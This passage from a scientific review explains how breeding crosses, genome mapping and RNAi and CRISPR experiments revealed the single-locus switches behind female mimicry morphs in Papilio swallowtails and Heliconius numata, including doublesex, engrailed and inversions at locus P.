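Repeated crossing could show whether the modifiers that improve a mimetic pattern are unlinked to the switch or right next to it. Suppose that one population has two copies of each of ten unlinked modifiers, and a foreign population has none. A first-generation hybrid female has one copy of each, ten in total. If she and her mimetic descendants keep mating with foreign butterflies, the next generation has five copies on average, and the one after that has two or three. The pattern should deteriorate with each generation, and it should vary among sisters because they inherit different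 modifiers. Modifiers right next to the switch would be inherited with it, so later generations would look much like the first hybrids.

Deshmukh and colleagues have divided *P. polytes* into three species, and some of Clarke and Sheppard's much earlier crosses between populations were in fact crosses between these species. NCBS reports that the species began to diverge about 4 million years ago and that their hybrids are less viable. After so long, the parents differ in many genes, so a blurred hindwing in a hybrid could come from a general disturbance of wing development rather than from the loss of modifiers that evolved to improve mimicry. If some kinds of hybrid die before adulthood, the morph ratios are also unreliable.

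Crosses within a population still indicate a single locus, but the case for locally evolved modifiers now depends more on evidence from *P. dardanus*.

### Mixed forms of *Papilio memnon*

Clarke and Sheppard's best evidence that a single locus could contain several elements came from *P. memnon*. They published one large set of crosses with Ian Thornton in 1968 and another in 1971. Brian Charlesworth, writing for the Royal Society, lists five traits that differ between the forms: the presence of tails, the hindwing pattern, the forewing pattern, the colour of a triangle at the base of the forewing, and the colour of the abdomen. Offspring normally inherit all five as a unit, but Clarke and Sheppard noted rare butterflies that combined traits of two mimics. These could be recombinants between five closely linked sites, one for each trait.

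If so, only certain mixtures should be common among the rare forms. Two forms that differ in all five traits can be mixed in 30 ways (2<sup>5</sup> − 2). A single exchange cuts the row of five sites at one of four points, so it can produce only eight of those mixtures. If the rare forms all belonged to one such set of eight, that would be good evidence for a row of linked sites.

A mixed butterfly could also arise without recombination, if it carried two different mimetic alleles, each dominant for some of the traits, or if a mutation altered one trait. Breeding from the butterfly can test whether it carries two ordinary alleles, because it would pass only one of them to each offspring, whereas a recombinant chromosome would transmit the whole mixture. To recognise a new exchange with confidence, researchers would need to compare the DNA on both sides of it. Charlesworth considers the crosses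 consistent with linked elements but not rigorous proof of them.

Later accounts disagree about whether recombinants occur. Komata, Lin and Fujiwara (2022), in *doublesex Controls Both Hindwing and Abdominal Mimicry Traits*, state that they do not, citing the 1968 and 1971 papers.

Their own experiments tested whether different traits need different genes. *Identification of doublesex alleles associated with the female-limited Batesian mimicry polymorphism* (Komata, Lin and colleagues, 2016) had reported two alleles of *doublesex* that corresponded exactly with mimetic and plain females, which made the gene the obvious candidate. The 2022 team used short RNA molecules to reduce the gene's activity in patches of the developing hindwing and abdomen. In mimetic females, the treated part of the hindwing lost its pale yellow and red spots, and the treated part of the abdomen turned from yellow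 to black. The team could not design RNA to target the mimetic allele alone, but RNA directed only at the plain allele changed neither trait, so the mimetic allele is probably responsible for both. They did not test the tails, which form in the caterpillar, before the stage at which they treated the hindwing.

So at least two of the five traits depend on the same gene. *Sex, butterflies and molecular biology* suggests that if a supergene is really one complicated gene, recombination within it could be an exchange between two of the gene's cis-regulatory elements (CREs), one needed in the wing and the other in the abdomen. One form of *P. polytes* appears to have exchanged part of *doublesex* itself in a similar way.

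The activity of *doublesex* in *P. memnon* makes this plausible. Early in the pupal stage, the mimetic allele was much more active in the hindwings of mimetic females than in those of males, but about equally active in the abdomens of both. Komata and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms regulate the gene in the hindwings and the abdomen. It now looks unlikely that separate genes control these two traits, but separate sites within the region might.

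The same researchers also propose that the hindwing pattern evolved first and the yellow abdomen later. *P. polytes* mimics the common rose even though its own abdomen is black, so a swallowtail can evidently benefit from mimicry without the second trait.

### Dominance in *Heliconius numata*

In *H. numata*, a butterfly with two ordinary alleles can show parts of both patterns. To measure how often this happens, Le Poul and colleagues crossed butterflies from populations near Tarapoto in northeastern Peru and analysed 843 individuals. Software aligned photographs of the wings and classed each point as black, orange or yellow. For 16 pairs of alleles, the team then compared butterflies with one copy of each allele to butterflies with two copies of the same allele.

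They calculated dominance as

*h* = (*T*<sub>ab</sub> − *T*<sub>bb</sub>) / (*T*<sub>aa</sub> − *T*<sub>bb</sub>).

Here *T* is the proportion of the wing that matches the typical *aa* pattern and differs from the typical *bb* pattern, and the subscripts give the butterfly's alleles. Roughly, *h* is the share of the differing area in which an *ab* butterfly looks like *aa*. With *a* as the more dominant allele, *h* ranges from 0.5 (neither allele dominates overall) to 1 (*a* dominates completely).

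The measured values ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.83 for alleles that occur in the same population and 0.71 for alleles from neighbouring populations. *H. numata* therefore shows the same contrast as *P. dardanus*, even though its mimicry is Müllerian and its switch is in a different part of the genome. However, the comparison involves only eight pairs of each kind, and two of the local pairs had values close to 0.5.

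Both exceptions have a reasonable explanation. The *elegans* and *aurora* morphs look so alike that an intermediate is probably still protected. Butterflies with one *tarapotensis* and one *arcuella* allele look quite different from either morph, but their mosaic pattern, known as *timaeus*, matches another group of distasteful butterflies in the area.

Butterflies with the *timaeus* pattern here carry one *tarapotensis* allele and one *arcuella* allele. When two of them mate, on average half of their offspring are *timaeus*, and the rest are *tarapotensis* or *arcuella*. Two existing alleles can therefore produce a mimetic pattern in a single generation, although selection may since have improved the mimicry.

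The researchers found two mechanisms behind these results. Some alleles, which they call ancestral, have the gene order of related species, while the derived alleles carry an inversion of about 400,000 DNA letters. The two ancestral alleles in the crosses, *silvana* and *illustris*, were completely recessive to derived alleles across the whole wing in every combination tested, whatever the colours.

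When a butterfly inherited two different derived alleles, its pattern depended on their colours. Black usually prevailed over orange, and both prevailed over yellow. This rule predicted the colour in 79% of the area where the parental patterns differed. One pattern can be cleanly dominant if it has the stronger colour nearly everywhere the two differ, but the result is a mosaic if each has the stronger colour in different places.

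The rule was much less accurate when one allele was ancestral, predicting only 63% of the colours. Yellow replaced the black of an ancestral allele at 37% of the relevant points, compared with 4% when both alleles were derived.

Haldane's sieve predicts that newer alleles will tend to be dominant, as they are here. But Le Poul and colleagues leave open whether the inversion captured alleles that were already dominant or linked modifiers made them dominant later. Either way, the cause of the dominance is probably in or near the inversion. Changes at the switch itself can therefore produce distinct morphs within a population, and some of the dominance in *P. dardanus* might have the same origin.

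### Presumed recombinants in the wild

In natural *H. numata* populations with several morphs, fewer than 0.7% of butterflies combine elements of different morphs without resembling a local model. In *Chromosomal rearrangements maintain a polymorphic supergene controlling butterfly mimicry*, Joron, Frezal and colleagues (2011) presume that these butterflies are recombinants and take them as confirmation that the locus has several functional elements.

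The mosaics from Le Poul's crosses suggest that some butterflies with mixed patterns could be the offspring of immigrants from a neighbouring population, without any recombination. Genetic tests would be needed to tell how many of the mixed butterflies are true recombinants.

The 0.7% figure is not a recombination rate either. Intermediates survive poorly, as Arias and colleagues found with their artificial butterflies, so adults with mixed patterns are probably rarer than the eggs that would produce them. A recombinant chromosome can also go unnoticed if the butterfly's other chromosome has a dominant allele.

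Joron and colleagues looked for recombination in 366 offspring from six broods and found none within a stretch of about 400,000 base pairs that contains the switch. In the matching region of the related species *Heliconius melpomene*, two wing-pattern loci recombine at a rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, 366 offspring should include about three recombinants, and the chance of finding none is about 4%. Markers elsewhere in the *H. numata* genome recombined significantly more often, which strengthens the case that something suppresses recombination at the switch. Still, if the rate were 0.3%, a sample of this size would contain no recombinants about a third of the time.

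### Why one locus need not mean one mutation

The stretch that *H. numata* inherits as a unit has at least 18 genes and could contain many mutations. Neither these broods nor the 3:1 ratio in a swallowtail can show how many mutations produced the difference between two morphs.

Nijhout (2003), in *Polymorphic mimicry in Papilio dardanus*, considered what the earliest mimics might have looked like by applying the large effects of the mimicry gene to the presumed ancestral pattern. The resulting pattern reasonably resembled distasteful models, so the gene might have produced a passable mimic before modifiers elsewhere in the genome improved it. But he used the effects of modern alleles, each of which may have accumulated several mutations, so the first mutation could have had a much smaller effect.

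## Genome mapping of the switch in three species

Breeding experiments showed that one locus separates the morphs in each species, but not which genes it contains. To find out, researchers first tracked DNA markers in the same kinds of cross. They then compared the genomes of many butterflies with different wing patterns.

### From crosses to association mapping

A marker is a site where the DNA sequence varies and a researcher can tell which version a butterfly has. In a cross, a marker close to the switch matches the wing pattern in nearly every daughter. The exceptions are daughters that inherited a chromosome that recombined between the two. Markers without exceptions outline the interval that must contain the switch. This interval is usually wide, because there are only a few hundred chances for recombination among a few hundred daughters.

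Association mapping uses recombination that has already happened in a population. Researchers sequence butterflies of each morph, preferably not close relatives, and count how often each version of every variable site occurs in each morph. They then calculate how likely a difference this large between morphs would be if the site were unrelated to the wing pattern.

When a scan covers enough sites, some will match the morphs by chance. Suppose a sample contains ten mimetic and ten plain butterflies, and at each site half of the 20 have two copies of one version and half have two copies of the other. There are 184,756 ways to divide the butterflies this way, and two of them match the morphs perfectly, so the probability of a chance match is about 1 in 92,000. In a scan of 675,000 such sites, about seven would match by chance. With 15 butterflies of each morph, the probability falls to about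 1 in 78 million, so even one chance match in the whole scan is unlikely.

A site can also match the pattern without affecting it. A new mutation arises on a chromosome that already has other variants, and it is inherited with them until recombination separates them. If two sites recombine at a rate *r* per generation, the association between them after *t* generations is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> of its original strength. When *r* is 0.001, 37% is left after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. When *r* is 0.00001, 95% is left even after 5,000. In an old polymorphism, only sites very close to the causal site should still match the morphs, so the association should form a narrow peak.

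### Why an inversion hides the cause

The recombination rate, *r*, between a flipped and an unflipped chromosome is close to zero along the whole inversion, so a variant 100,000 base pairs from the causal variant can match the wing pattern as well as one right beside it.

Suppose every chromosome with the mimetic allele has A, T and G at three sites, and every chromosome with the plain allele has C, C and A. Only the T changes the wing. In any sample of butterflies, the counts at the three sites are identical, so a statistical test gives all three the same score. Sequencing another thousand butterflies would raise all three scores equally.

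An old inversion can contain hundreds of such variants, some captured when the segment flipped and others gained later, but only a few affect the wing.

### *doublesex* in the common Mormon and its relatives

The team that first traced the switch to a gene, in 2014, used butterflies from the Philippines, which Deshmukh and colleagues now assign to *P. alphenor*. The team mated males carrying one copy of each allele with plain females and raised nine families with a total of 443 daughters, 229 plain and 214 mimetic.

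One marker matched the pattern in all 395 daughters with a result. A second had 10 exceptions among 424 daughters, and a third had 19 among 381. No daughter was an exception at both the second and third markers, so these two had to be on opposite sides of the switch. If they had been on the same side, a daughter whose chromosome had recombined between the switch and the nearer marker would almost always have been an exception at the farther one too. With more markers, the team narrowed the interval containing the switch to 300,000 base pairs and five genes.

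One of the five was *doublesex*. The team then sequenced the genomes of 15 mimetic and 15 plain butterflies. Many variants in *doublesex* matched the morphs perfectly, while those just outside it matched only weakly. The perfect matches spanned about 120,000 base pairs, and the sequences suggested that this stretch was inverted in mimetic butterflies. The researchers tested this by trying to copy a short piece of DNA across one end of the suspected inversion, which works only if the chromosome is not inverted. The copying worked in all ten plain females and none of the ten mimetic ones. The inversion contained *doublesex* and no other gene.

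The butterflies came from a laboratory colony, so many were probably related, and relatives share long stretches of DNA that have nothing to do with the wing. The genome-wide part of the comparison also used only 55 million base pairs of assembled sequence, about a quarter of the genome. The crosses largely compensate for these limitations because they would have revealed a second large-effect locus on another chromosome.

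In 2015, a second team identified the same gene using wild-caught butterflies. Using 51 daughters from crosses, they mapped the switch to an 800,000-base-pair region of chromosome 25. They then compared 28 plain and 26 mimetic females from the Ryukyu Islands and found eight variants in *doublesex* strongly associated with the pattern. They found no association at the markers they tested within a million base pairs on either side of the inversion.

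This team also sequenced a female with one copy of each allele and assembled her two versions of the region separately. The plain version was about 123,000 base pairs long and the mimetic one about 137,000. The two versions differed at 23.9% of the positions the team could align, compared with 0.25% for the two copies of the genome as a whole. No other stretch on the chromosomes that both sexes share was so long and so different. The plain version has the same orientation as the region in nearly all the other butterfly and moth genomes the team examined, so the mimetic version is probably the one that flipped.

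The 2014 team had found a much smaller difference, counting 1,044 sites at which the mimetic and plain alleles consistently differed, or about 1% of the gene. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the methods. The 2014 team matched short fragments of DNA to a single reference sequence, and fragments that differ too much from the reference can't be placed and aren't counted. Even a fairly small difference can make matching difficult. According to the notes to a later genome dataset, *Draft Papilio alphenor assembly and annotation*, RNA sequences from *P. alphenor* matched poorly to a *P. polytes* reference from Japan, although the two differ at only about 5.1% of positions. At 24%, far more fragments would be lost. The higher figure may also be somewhat inflated, because alignment software can pair up letters that don't correspond when two sequences are very different.

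Lost fragments could also explain an odd result from 2014. The differences were more than seven times as dense in the protein-coding parts of *doublesex* as in the rest of the gene. Coding DNA usually changes more slowly than the DNA around it, and in the 2015 comparison the coding parts were among the best-preserved stretches. The 2014 team reported 25 amino acid differences between the two proteins, none in the parts that attach to DNA or join two copies of the protein, and speculated that the altered protein might contribute to mimicry. The density of coding differences now looks like weak support for that idea.

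The role of *doublesex* helps explain why only females are mimics. Male and female insects make different forms of the Doublesex protein, so the gene already acts differently in the two sexes. Mimetic and plain females make the same forms but in different amounts, although the 2014 team had expected the forms themselves to differ.

Although the inversion contains only one gene, others may be involved. The 2015 team found that three stretches of DNA near one end of the inversion were more active in the wings of mimetic females. One was a neighbouring gene, *UXT*, whose coding sequence was unchanged but whose starting point had moved. An inversion can therefore affect genes outside it by changing the DNA next to them. The best evidence that *doublesex* itself is responsible comes from experiments that reduce its activity. *A shared gene but distinct dynamics regulate mimicry polymorphisms*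 (Sheikh, Doellman and colleagues, 2025) reports that such experiments produced male-like patterns in females of several related species.

### *engrailed* and *invected* in *Papilio dardanus*

The switch in *P. dardanus* is in a different part of the genome. In *Colour pattern specification in the Mocker swallowtail Papilio dardanus*, Clark, Brown and colleagues (2008) looked for developmental genes that were inherited together with the colour forms. In a family that could reveal recombination in the father, *invected* matched the difference between *hippocoon* and *cenea* perfectly. The two markers on either side of it were 13.9 centimorgans apart, or recombination in roughly one offspring in seven. Recombination had separated the switch from these markers four times, but never from *invected*.

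A perfect match in one family shows only that a gene is near the switch, so Clark and colleagues also considered *engrailed*, a closely related gene next to *invected*. Both genes code for transcription factors involved in the eyespots of other butterflies.

In 2014, Timmermans and colleagues sequenced the region and tested more markers in the same family. Two offspring had recombined just beyond *invected*, which ruled out five genes on that side. The remaining interval was less than 500,000 base pairs long and contained 24 genes.

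These genes were in the same order as in *Heliconius melpomene* and the silk moth, which counts against the idea that chromosome rearrangements brought scattered mimicry genes together in *P. dardanus*. The shared order is equally consistent with the linkage sieve and a single-gene switch.

To find out which of the 24 genes mattered, Timmermans and colleagues examined 97 East African butterflies of five morphs. They sequenced short pieces of 12 genes in and around the interval and four genes elsewhere, and found 220 variants common enough to test. Because a female with a dominant allele can carry a recessive one without showing it, they compared each morph only with those below it in the dominance hierarchy.

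The association was strongest at *engrailed*. All five *planemoides* females had particular variants there, and so did nearly all the *poultoni* females. *Cenea* was also associated with variants in *engrailed*, but no single variant occurred in every *cenea* female. Variants in different genes were mostly only weakly associated with one another, so the interval as a whole doesn't behave like a single inherited unit.

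*Lamborni* was the exception. Its females had distinctive variants in several neighbouring genes and an eight-letter deletion in *engrailed*. A deletion of that length garbles the protein, which was surprising in a gene that insects need as embryos, but these butterflies also had intact copies of the gene. At some sites a single *lamborni* female had three versions of the sequence, one more than two chromosomes can normally hold, so one chromosome must have an extra copy of the region.

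As with an inversion, the variant responsible for the pattern is hard to identify because variants along the whole length of the duplication match *lamborni*. The extra copy might alter the activity of the intact *engrailed* gene beside it, or it might have no effect on the wing and be inherited with a variant that does. Timmermans and colleagues left both possibilities open and called for functional tests to confirm the role of *engrailed*.

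Thompson, Timmermans and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary genetics of highly divergent alleles of the mimicry locus*, compared versions of *engrailed* from *P. dardanus* and 29 other species. If a mimetic allele had come from another species by hybridisation, its sequence should resemble that species' version more than the other *P. dardanus* alleles. They found no sign of this, as all the *P. dardanus* alleles grouped together, including the unusual ones found in *planemoides* and *poultoni*.

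Those two alleles differ from the rest mainly at sites that change the protein. They also share five changes, three of which affect the protein, and the researchers could not rule out that both alleles descend from one unusual ancestor. One change found only in the *planemoides* allele is in a part of the protein that is normally the same across species and helps *engrailed* turn other genes off.

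Thompson and colleagues caution that the altered protein may not be what produces the new patterns. Dominant mimetic alleles are often rare, and a rare allele is nearly always paired with a different one. If the rare allele's protein works poorly, the butterfly's other copy can compensate. Harmful changes can therefore build up in a dominant allele that produces a useful wing pattern, and they will be as closely associated with the morph as the change that causes the pattern.

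The sampled South African population has neither of these morphs, yet its variation in *engrailed* was also unusual in a McDonald–Kreitman test. This test compares the proportion of variants within a species that change the protein with the proportion of fixed differences between species that do. In the *P. dardanus* population, 15 of 31 variants changed the protein, compared with 4 of 25 fixed differences between *P. dardanus* and *Papilio rex*. Such an excess is expected if selection keeps several versions of a gene in a population, although an accumulation of mildly harmful variants could also contribute. In the East African sample, another test for long-term balancing selection, based on the overall amount of variation, was not significant for any gene after correction for the number of tests.

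Both 2014 studies relied on coding DNA. In the study of 97 butterflies, the sequenced pieces covered less than 1% of the interval and left out the long non-coding stretches where CREs would be. Neither study linked the most recessive morphs to a distinctive allele, perhaps because the relevant differences are in DNA they did not examine.

Timmermans, Srivathsan and colleagues (2020), in *Mimicry diversification in Papilio dardanus via a genomic inversion*, assembled a draft genome and sequenced butterflies of three morphs. The morphs differed most in the regulatory region of *engrailed*, where the team found an inversion of about 40,000 base pairs associated with the *cenea* morph. The *hippocoonides* morph lacked the inversion, as did populations elsewhere whose females are not mimics.

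*Hippocoonides* is itself a mimic, so *P. dardanus* can produce a mimetic pattern without this inversion. The 2020 team described the inversion's role in producing the *cenea* pattern as "currently unknown". It could have changed the wing directly by moving a CRE closer to a gene or farther away, which would make it a single mutation with a potentially large effect. It could also have kept together variants that already produced *cenea*, or it could lie near the real cause without affecting the pattern itself. A direct test would be to flip the same segment in a *hippocoonides* butterfly and see whether the wing changes.

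### Locus *P* in *Heliconius numata*

In most *Heliconius* species, several loci on different chromosomes control the wing pattern, but in *H. numata* a single locus, called *P*, determines the morph. *A Conserved Supergene Locus Controls Colour Pattern Diversity in Heliconius Butterflies* matches *P* to a cluster of neighbouring loci in *H. melpomene*, each of which affects a different part of the pattern.

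Joron and colleagues, who found no recombination across *P* in the 366 offspring they studied, traced this to differences in gene order. They sequenced the region from several butterflies and found three different orders. One matched *H. melpomene* and is presumably ancestral, and the other two contained flipped segments. In 31 wild butterflies of four morphs, the gene order matched the wing pattern perfectly once the team allowed for dominance. The recessive morph *silvana* had two copies of the ancestral order, *bicoloratus* always had one of the rearranged orders, and *aurora* and *tarapotensis* had the other.

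A cheaper test of 156 butterflies agreed closely, but it did not detect the expected rearrangement in two of 32 *bicoloratus* butterflies. A variant near the end of the rearranged segment may have caused the test to fail. If the two butterflies do lack the rearrangement, the break in the chromosome does not itself produce the *bicoloratus* pattern.

*H. numata* clearly shows how an inversion can make it hard to identify what causes the differences between morphs. In a population near Yurimaguas in Peru, Joron and colleagues compared 25 *silvana* butterflies with 34 of the *aurora* and *arcuella* forms. They found 39 variants in six genes that matched the morphs perfectly, and the matching stopped abruptly outside the rearranged region. Similar-looking morphs in French Guiana, 2,900 kilometres away, had the same rearrangements. This consistency makes a coincidence of local ancestry unlikely,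 but it doesn't help identify which of the 39 variants is responsible.

In *Supergene formation* (2022), Jay, Leroy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing butterflies with the same arrangement. Two chromosomes with the same inversions still recombine normally, so variants close to a cause should stand out from those farther away.

The researchers first sorted 131 sequenced butterflies by which inversions they carried at *P*. It has up to three adjacent inversions, P1 (about 400,000 base pairs), P2 (about 200,000) and P3 (about 1.2 million). Thirty-eight butterflies had no inversion on either chromosome. Another 20 had at least one chromosome with P1 alone but none with all three inversions, and 73 had at least one chromosome with all three.

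The team recorded the colour of about 100,000 points on the wings, using the same method as Le Poul and colleagues. They then used a standard statistical method to reduce these points to a few combined measures of how the patterns varied. Six such measures captured 58% of the variation. After the team excluded damaged wings and a genetically distinct Brazilian population, 102 butterflies remained.

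When the team analysed all the butterflies together, the whole of *P* was associated with the wing pattern, as expected. They then repeated the analysis separately for butterflies without inversions and for those with all three, leaving out butterflies with P1 alone because they looked too similar to one another to be useful. The separate analyses produced distinct peaks of association, especially when the team examined one part or colour of the wing at a time. They identified 19 regions inside the supergene associated with some feature of the pattern.

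Different regions were associated with different features, such as a yellow band across the middle of the forewing, yellow patches at its tip and the amount of black on the hindwing. Some of the association peaks were in separate parts of one gene, *cortex*, which also affects wing patterns in other *Heliconius* species. Of the three most strongly associated variants in each region, 57 in total, only one changed a protein. Like the swallowtail results, this suggests that most of the relevant changes affect when and where genes are active.

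The count of 19 peaks is an estimate, because Jay and colleagues picked them out by eye and note that their list is not exhaustive, particularly around *cortex*, where the peaks run together. Some peaks may also have no effect of their own. If every morph with a yellow band also has little black on the hindwing, a variant that controls only the band will be associated with both traits. Selection can also produce misleading associations by keeping variants at different sites together even though they could recombine. These possibilities are hard to separate with only 102 butterflies.

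Still, it is hard to explain all the peaks as side effects of one mutation. The team found no further inversion that might link them, and regions associated with similar features had different sets of carriers. Several genes near the peaks, including *cortex*, *parn* and *wash*, were also active at different levels in the developing wings of butterflies with and without the inversions. *P* most likely contains many separate functional elements, as a supergene in the classical sense must.

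### Elements added after the inversions

An inversion happens on one chromosome, so it begins with a single version of every site inside it. Butterflies with all three inversions now include several morphs, such as *aurora* and *tarapotensis*, which differ in the yellow band and in the spots at the tip of the forewing. Jay and colleagues reason that the variants behind such differences must have evolved after the inversions formed.

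This argument has one exception, because double exchanges and gene conversion occasionally carry a variant into an inverted chromosome. A variant found in only some inverted chromosomes could therefore be older than the inversion. Even then, it entered them after the inversion formed, so the mimetic combination was still changing.

Other elements probably predate the inversions. Some regions, including part of *parn*, were associated with the wing pattern in butterflies with and without inversions, and *cortex*, *parn* and *wash* are also associated with wing patterns in other species. The inversions could have spread because they kept useful combinations of variants at these genes together. P1 has a more complicated history because it passed between species by hybridisation.

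On this account, *P* grew as inversions locked together elements that already affected the wing and selection then added new ones nearby. The linkage sieve predicts the second step. In *Heliconius ismenius*, the closest relative of *H. numata*, most of the variation in similar-looking patterns comes from chromosomes 10 and 18 instead, and chromosome 15, which contains *P*, has only minor effects.

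The evidence that some elements are new is weaker than the evidence that there are several. Jay and colleagues call some regions new partly because they found no association there in butterflies without inversions. But they had few such butterflies, and their wings varied less, so the study could have missed a real effect.

### Three different architectures

The table compares what mapping has shown about the three switches.

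| | *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* | *P. dardanus* | *H. numata* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | *doublesex*, chromosome 25 | *engrailed*–*invected* region | Locus *P*, chromosome 15 |
| Rearrangements | One inversion of roughly 120,000–150,000 base pairs | An inversion of 40,000 base pairs in *cenea*; a duplication in *lamborni* | Up to three inversions, of about 400,000, 200,000 and 1.2 million base pairs |
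| Morphs without a known inversion | Plain females | *Hippocoonides* and others | *Silvana* and other recessive morphs |
| Genes involved | *doublesex*; neighbours may contribute | *engrailed* most likely; *invected* possible | Probably several, including *cortex* |
| Evidence from mapping for several elements | Weak, because all the variants in the inversion match equally well | Weak; coding variants of unknown effect | Strong; 19 associated regions |

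The three switches have little in common beyond producing distinct morphs from one locus. Each of the two swallowtail switches seems to depend mainly on one gene, but the two genes are different and unlinked. The *H. numata* switch is the closest to Darlington and Mather's original concept of a supergene, with several genes inherited together as a unit.

### Which variants matter, and in what order they arose

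Mapping can exclude most of the genome. In the common Mormon, it narrowed the search from more than 200 million base pairs to just over 100,000. More mapping of the same kind does little to narrow it further. For that, researchers need either a rare recombinant chromosome, which has only some of the mimetic variants, or an experiment that changes one element at a time. VanKuren and colleagues used such experiments to find the four necessary CREs of *doublesex*.

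Mapping also cannot show the order in which those four elements arose. Four changes can occur in 24 orders, and an association study of today's butterflies would give the same result for each. The inversion could have come before, between or after them. The 2015 team therefore left open whether the inversion played any part in the origin of the polymorphism.

Association mapping, like a cross, can't detect a modifier that every member of the species now has. A single peak at *doublesex* is therefore compatible with Fisher's theory. Modifiers that still vary could also go unnoticed if their effects are small, because 30 butterflies are too few to detect much besides the switch.

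Mapping also provides little information about how large an effect the first change had, because it can't separate the effects of the changes that have accumulated on the mimetic allele. To work out which change came first, researchers need to find species or populations that have only some of them.

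## Experiments that disable the switch and its parts

Mapping could not show which variants in the common Mormon's inversion shape the wing. To find out, researchers disable one gene or one short piece of DNA in a developing butterfly and look at the resulting wing.

### How a patch of altered wing reveals a gene's role

A cell makes a protein by first copying the gene into messenger RNA. In RNA interference, researchers supply short RNA molecules that match the target gene, and the cell uses them to recognise and cut up those copies. The gene stays intact, but the cell temporarily makes less of its protein, an effect biologists call a knockdown.

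The cells of butterflies and moths rarely take up such RNA unaided, so researchers inject it into one hindwing just after the insect becomes a pupa and apply brief electric pulses. RNA has a negative charge, so it moves towards the positive electrode and enters the cells there. This affects one patch of the adult's wing, and the untreated hindwing shows how that patch would otherwise have looked.

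CRISPR alters the DNA itself. A guide RNA leads the protein Cas9 to a matching site in the genome, where Cas9 cuts the chromosome. The cell often loses some DNA when it repairs the cut, and two cuts close together can remove the segment between them. Researchers inject the guide RNA and Cas9 into freshly laid eggs. Cas9 usually alters only some of the embryo's cells, and each cell passes its DNA to its descendants, so the adult is a mosaic of altered and normal patches.

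If red spots disappear from wing patches that lack a gene, the wing needs that gene to make red spots, but the gene doesn't necessarily cause the difference between morphs. Mimetic and plain females need many of the same genes to build a wing, and most of these don't differ between them. An experiment tests the switch itself only if it targets something that differs between the two alleles.

### One allele turns on a pattern and suppresses another

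The team that identified *doublesex* in Japanese butterflies in 2015 could target one allele at a time because the mimetic and plain alleles differ enough for a short RNA to match only one of them. When the researchers knocked down the mimetic allele across the whole hindwing of mimetic females, the wing developed the plain pattern. When they treated only part of the wing, the red spots and white patch largely disappeared there, and white markings appeared where a plain female would have them. Knocking down the plain allele in mimetic females had no visible effect. The team repeated each experiment in more than three butterflies.

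The new white markings are better evidence than the missing red ones, because damage from an injection could spoil a marking but would hardly produce the other morph's markings in the right places. In *How to switch the mimetic wing pattern*, one of the researchers recalls expecting only that the mimetic pattern would disappear. The mimetic allele evidently suppresses the plain pattern as well as adding red and white to the wing.

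The plain allele also has a small effect, making females slightly different from males. Males and plain females look almost identical in ordinary light, but under ultraviolet light one of the pale hindwing spots glows brightly only in males. In 2022, the same laboratory reported that this spot also glowed in plain females after a *doublesex* knockdown.

### Genes that respond to the switch

In *The mimetic wing pattern of Papilio polytes butterflies*, Iijima, Yoda and Fujiwara (2019) looked for the genes that the mimetic allele controls. They knocked down the allele in one hindwing of each mimetic pupa and compared it with the other hindwing, which avoids confusing the allele's effects with differences between individuals. On each of the first three days after pupation, between 630 and 726 genes differed in activity between the two wings. More than four-fifths of them were more active in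 the treated wing, so the mimetic allele seems mostly to reduce the activity of other genes, directly or indirectly. The team compared only one pair of wings per day, so the genes on the list are candidates for further tests.

They followed up three of the genes, *Wnt1*, *Wnt6* and *abdominal-A*. The two *Wnt* genes code for signalling proteins and are most active on the second day in mimetic females, but almost inactive in plain females. *abdominal-A* is active mainly in plain females on the first day. Knocking down the mimetic *doublesex* allele reduced the activity of both *Wnt* genes and increased that of *abdominal-A*. Knocking down any of the three left the allele's activity unchanged, so *doublesex* controls them and not the other way round.

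When Iijima and colleagues knocked down both *Wnt* genes in mimetic females, the red spots shrank and the white area became more like that of the plain form, but the full white band did not appear. Knocking down *abdominal-A* in plain females made a white spot at the wing's edge spread into its neighbours, but had no effect in mimetic females. Each gene accounts for only part of a pattern, so changing any one of them cannot switch the whole pattern as a change in *doublesex* can.

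One copy of *H* is enough to produce the mimetic pattern, but the same study found that dominance is not quite complete. In a laboratory stock from Japan, *HH* females had larger red areas and smaller white areas than *Hh* females. *Wnt1* was also more active in the red areas of *HH* females. The study did not test whether birds treat the two kinds of mimic differently.

### Conflicting results on *U3X*

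The inversion also contains *U3X*, a gene that exists only on mimetic chromosomes and produces a long non-coding RNA rather than a protein. In the 2022 experiments on *P. polytes*, the Tokyo laboratory knocked down *U3X* in mimetic females. The pale patch stretched downwards and some red markings grew. The mimetic allele of *doublesex* also became less active, which suggests that *U3X* helps to turn it on.

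This explanation doesn't fully fit the wing patterns. If *U3X* acted mainly by raising *doublesex* activity, its loss should have made the wings plainer. The measured drop in *U3X* was also not statistically significant. The researchers note that the neighbouring gene *UXT* became more active at the same time, which may complicate the results.

Knocking down *UXT* flattened the pale patch and reduced the red spots. Disrupting the gene with CRISPR had a similar effect, although only 21 of 294 injected eggs produced adults, and only eight of these were mimetic females. Knocking down *sir2*, a gene just outside the inversion, also changed the pattern. The laboratory concluded that the supergene includes several genes, some outside the inversion. The experiments show that a mimetic wing needs *UXT*, but the mimetic and plain alleles have the same *UXT* coding sequence, and the experiments don't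 show that a change in *UXT* helped to create the pattern.

VanKuren and colleagues found no sign that *U3X* matters in *P. alphenor*. They used CRISPR to target its promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying into RNA begins, and saw no change in the wings. They suspect that the two species differ, but the difference in methods could also explain the conflicting results. Short RNAs sometimes reduce the activity of unintended genes, and a mosaic butterfly can look normal if the deletion missed the relevant cells. Using both methods in both species could show which explanation is right.

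### Six new regulatory elements

The two alleles make nearly identical versions of DSX, the protein that *doublesex* codes for, so VanKuren and colleagues expected the important differences to be in the gene's CREs. Active CREs lie in loosely packed DNA that proteins can reach. The team treated early pupal wings with an enzyme that cuts into such DNA, and found 28 open sites in the mimetic allele and 33 in the plain one.

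They then searched for the same sequences in *P. polytes* and in three related species that have only one female form. Every site in the plain allele also occurred in the plain allele of *P. polytes* and in at least two of the related species. Six sites occurred only in the mimetic alleles of *P. alphenor* and *P. polytes*. Five of these were in or near *doublesex*, and the other was at the promoter of *U3X*. The simplest explanation is that the mimetic allele gained these six sites.

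All six were open in early pupal wings, where *doublesex* activity spikes in mimetic females, but closed in heads and in older pupal wings. This pattern makes them plausible causes of the spike and helps explain how the gene could gain a new role in the wing without disrupting sexual development elsewhere in the body.

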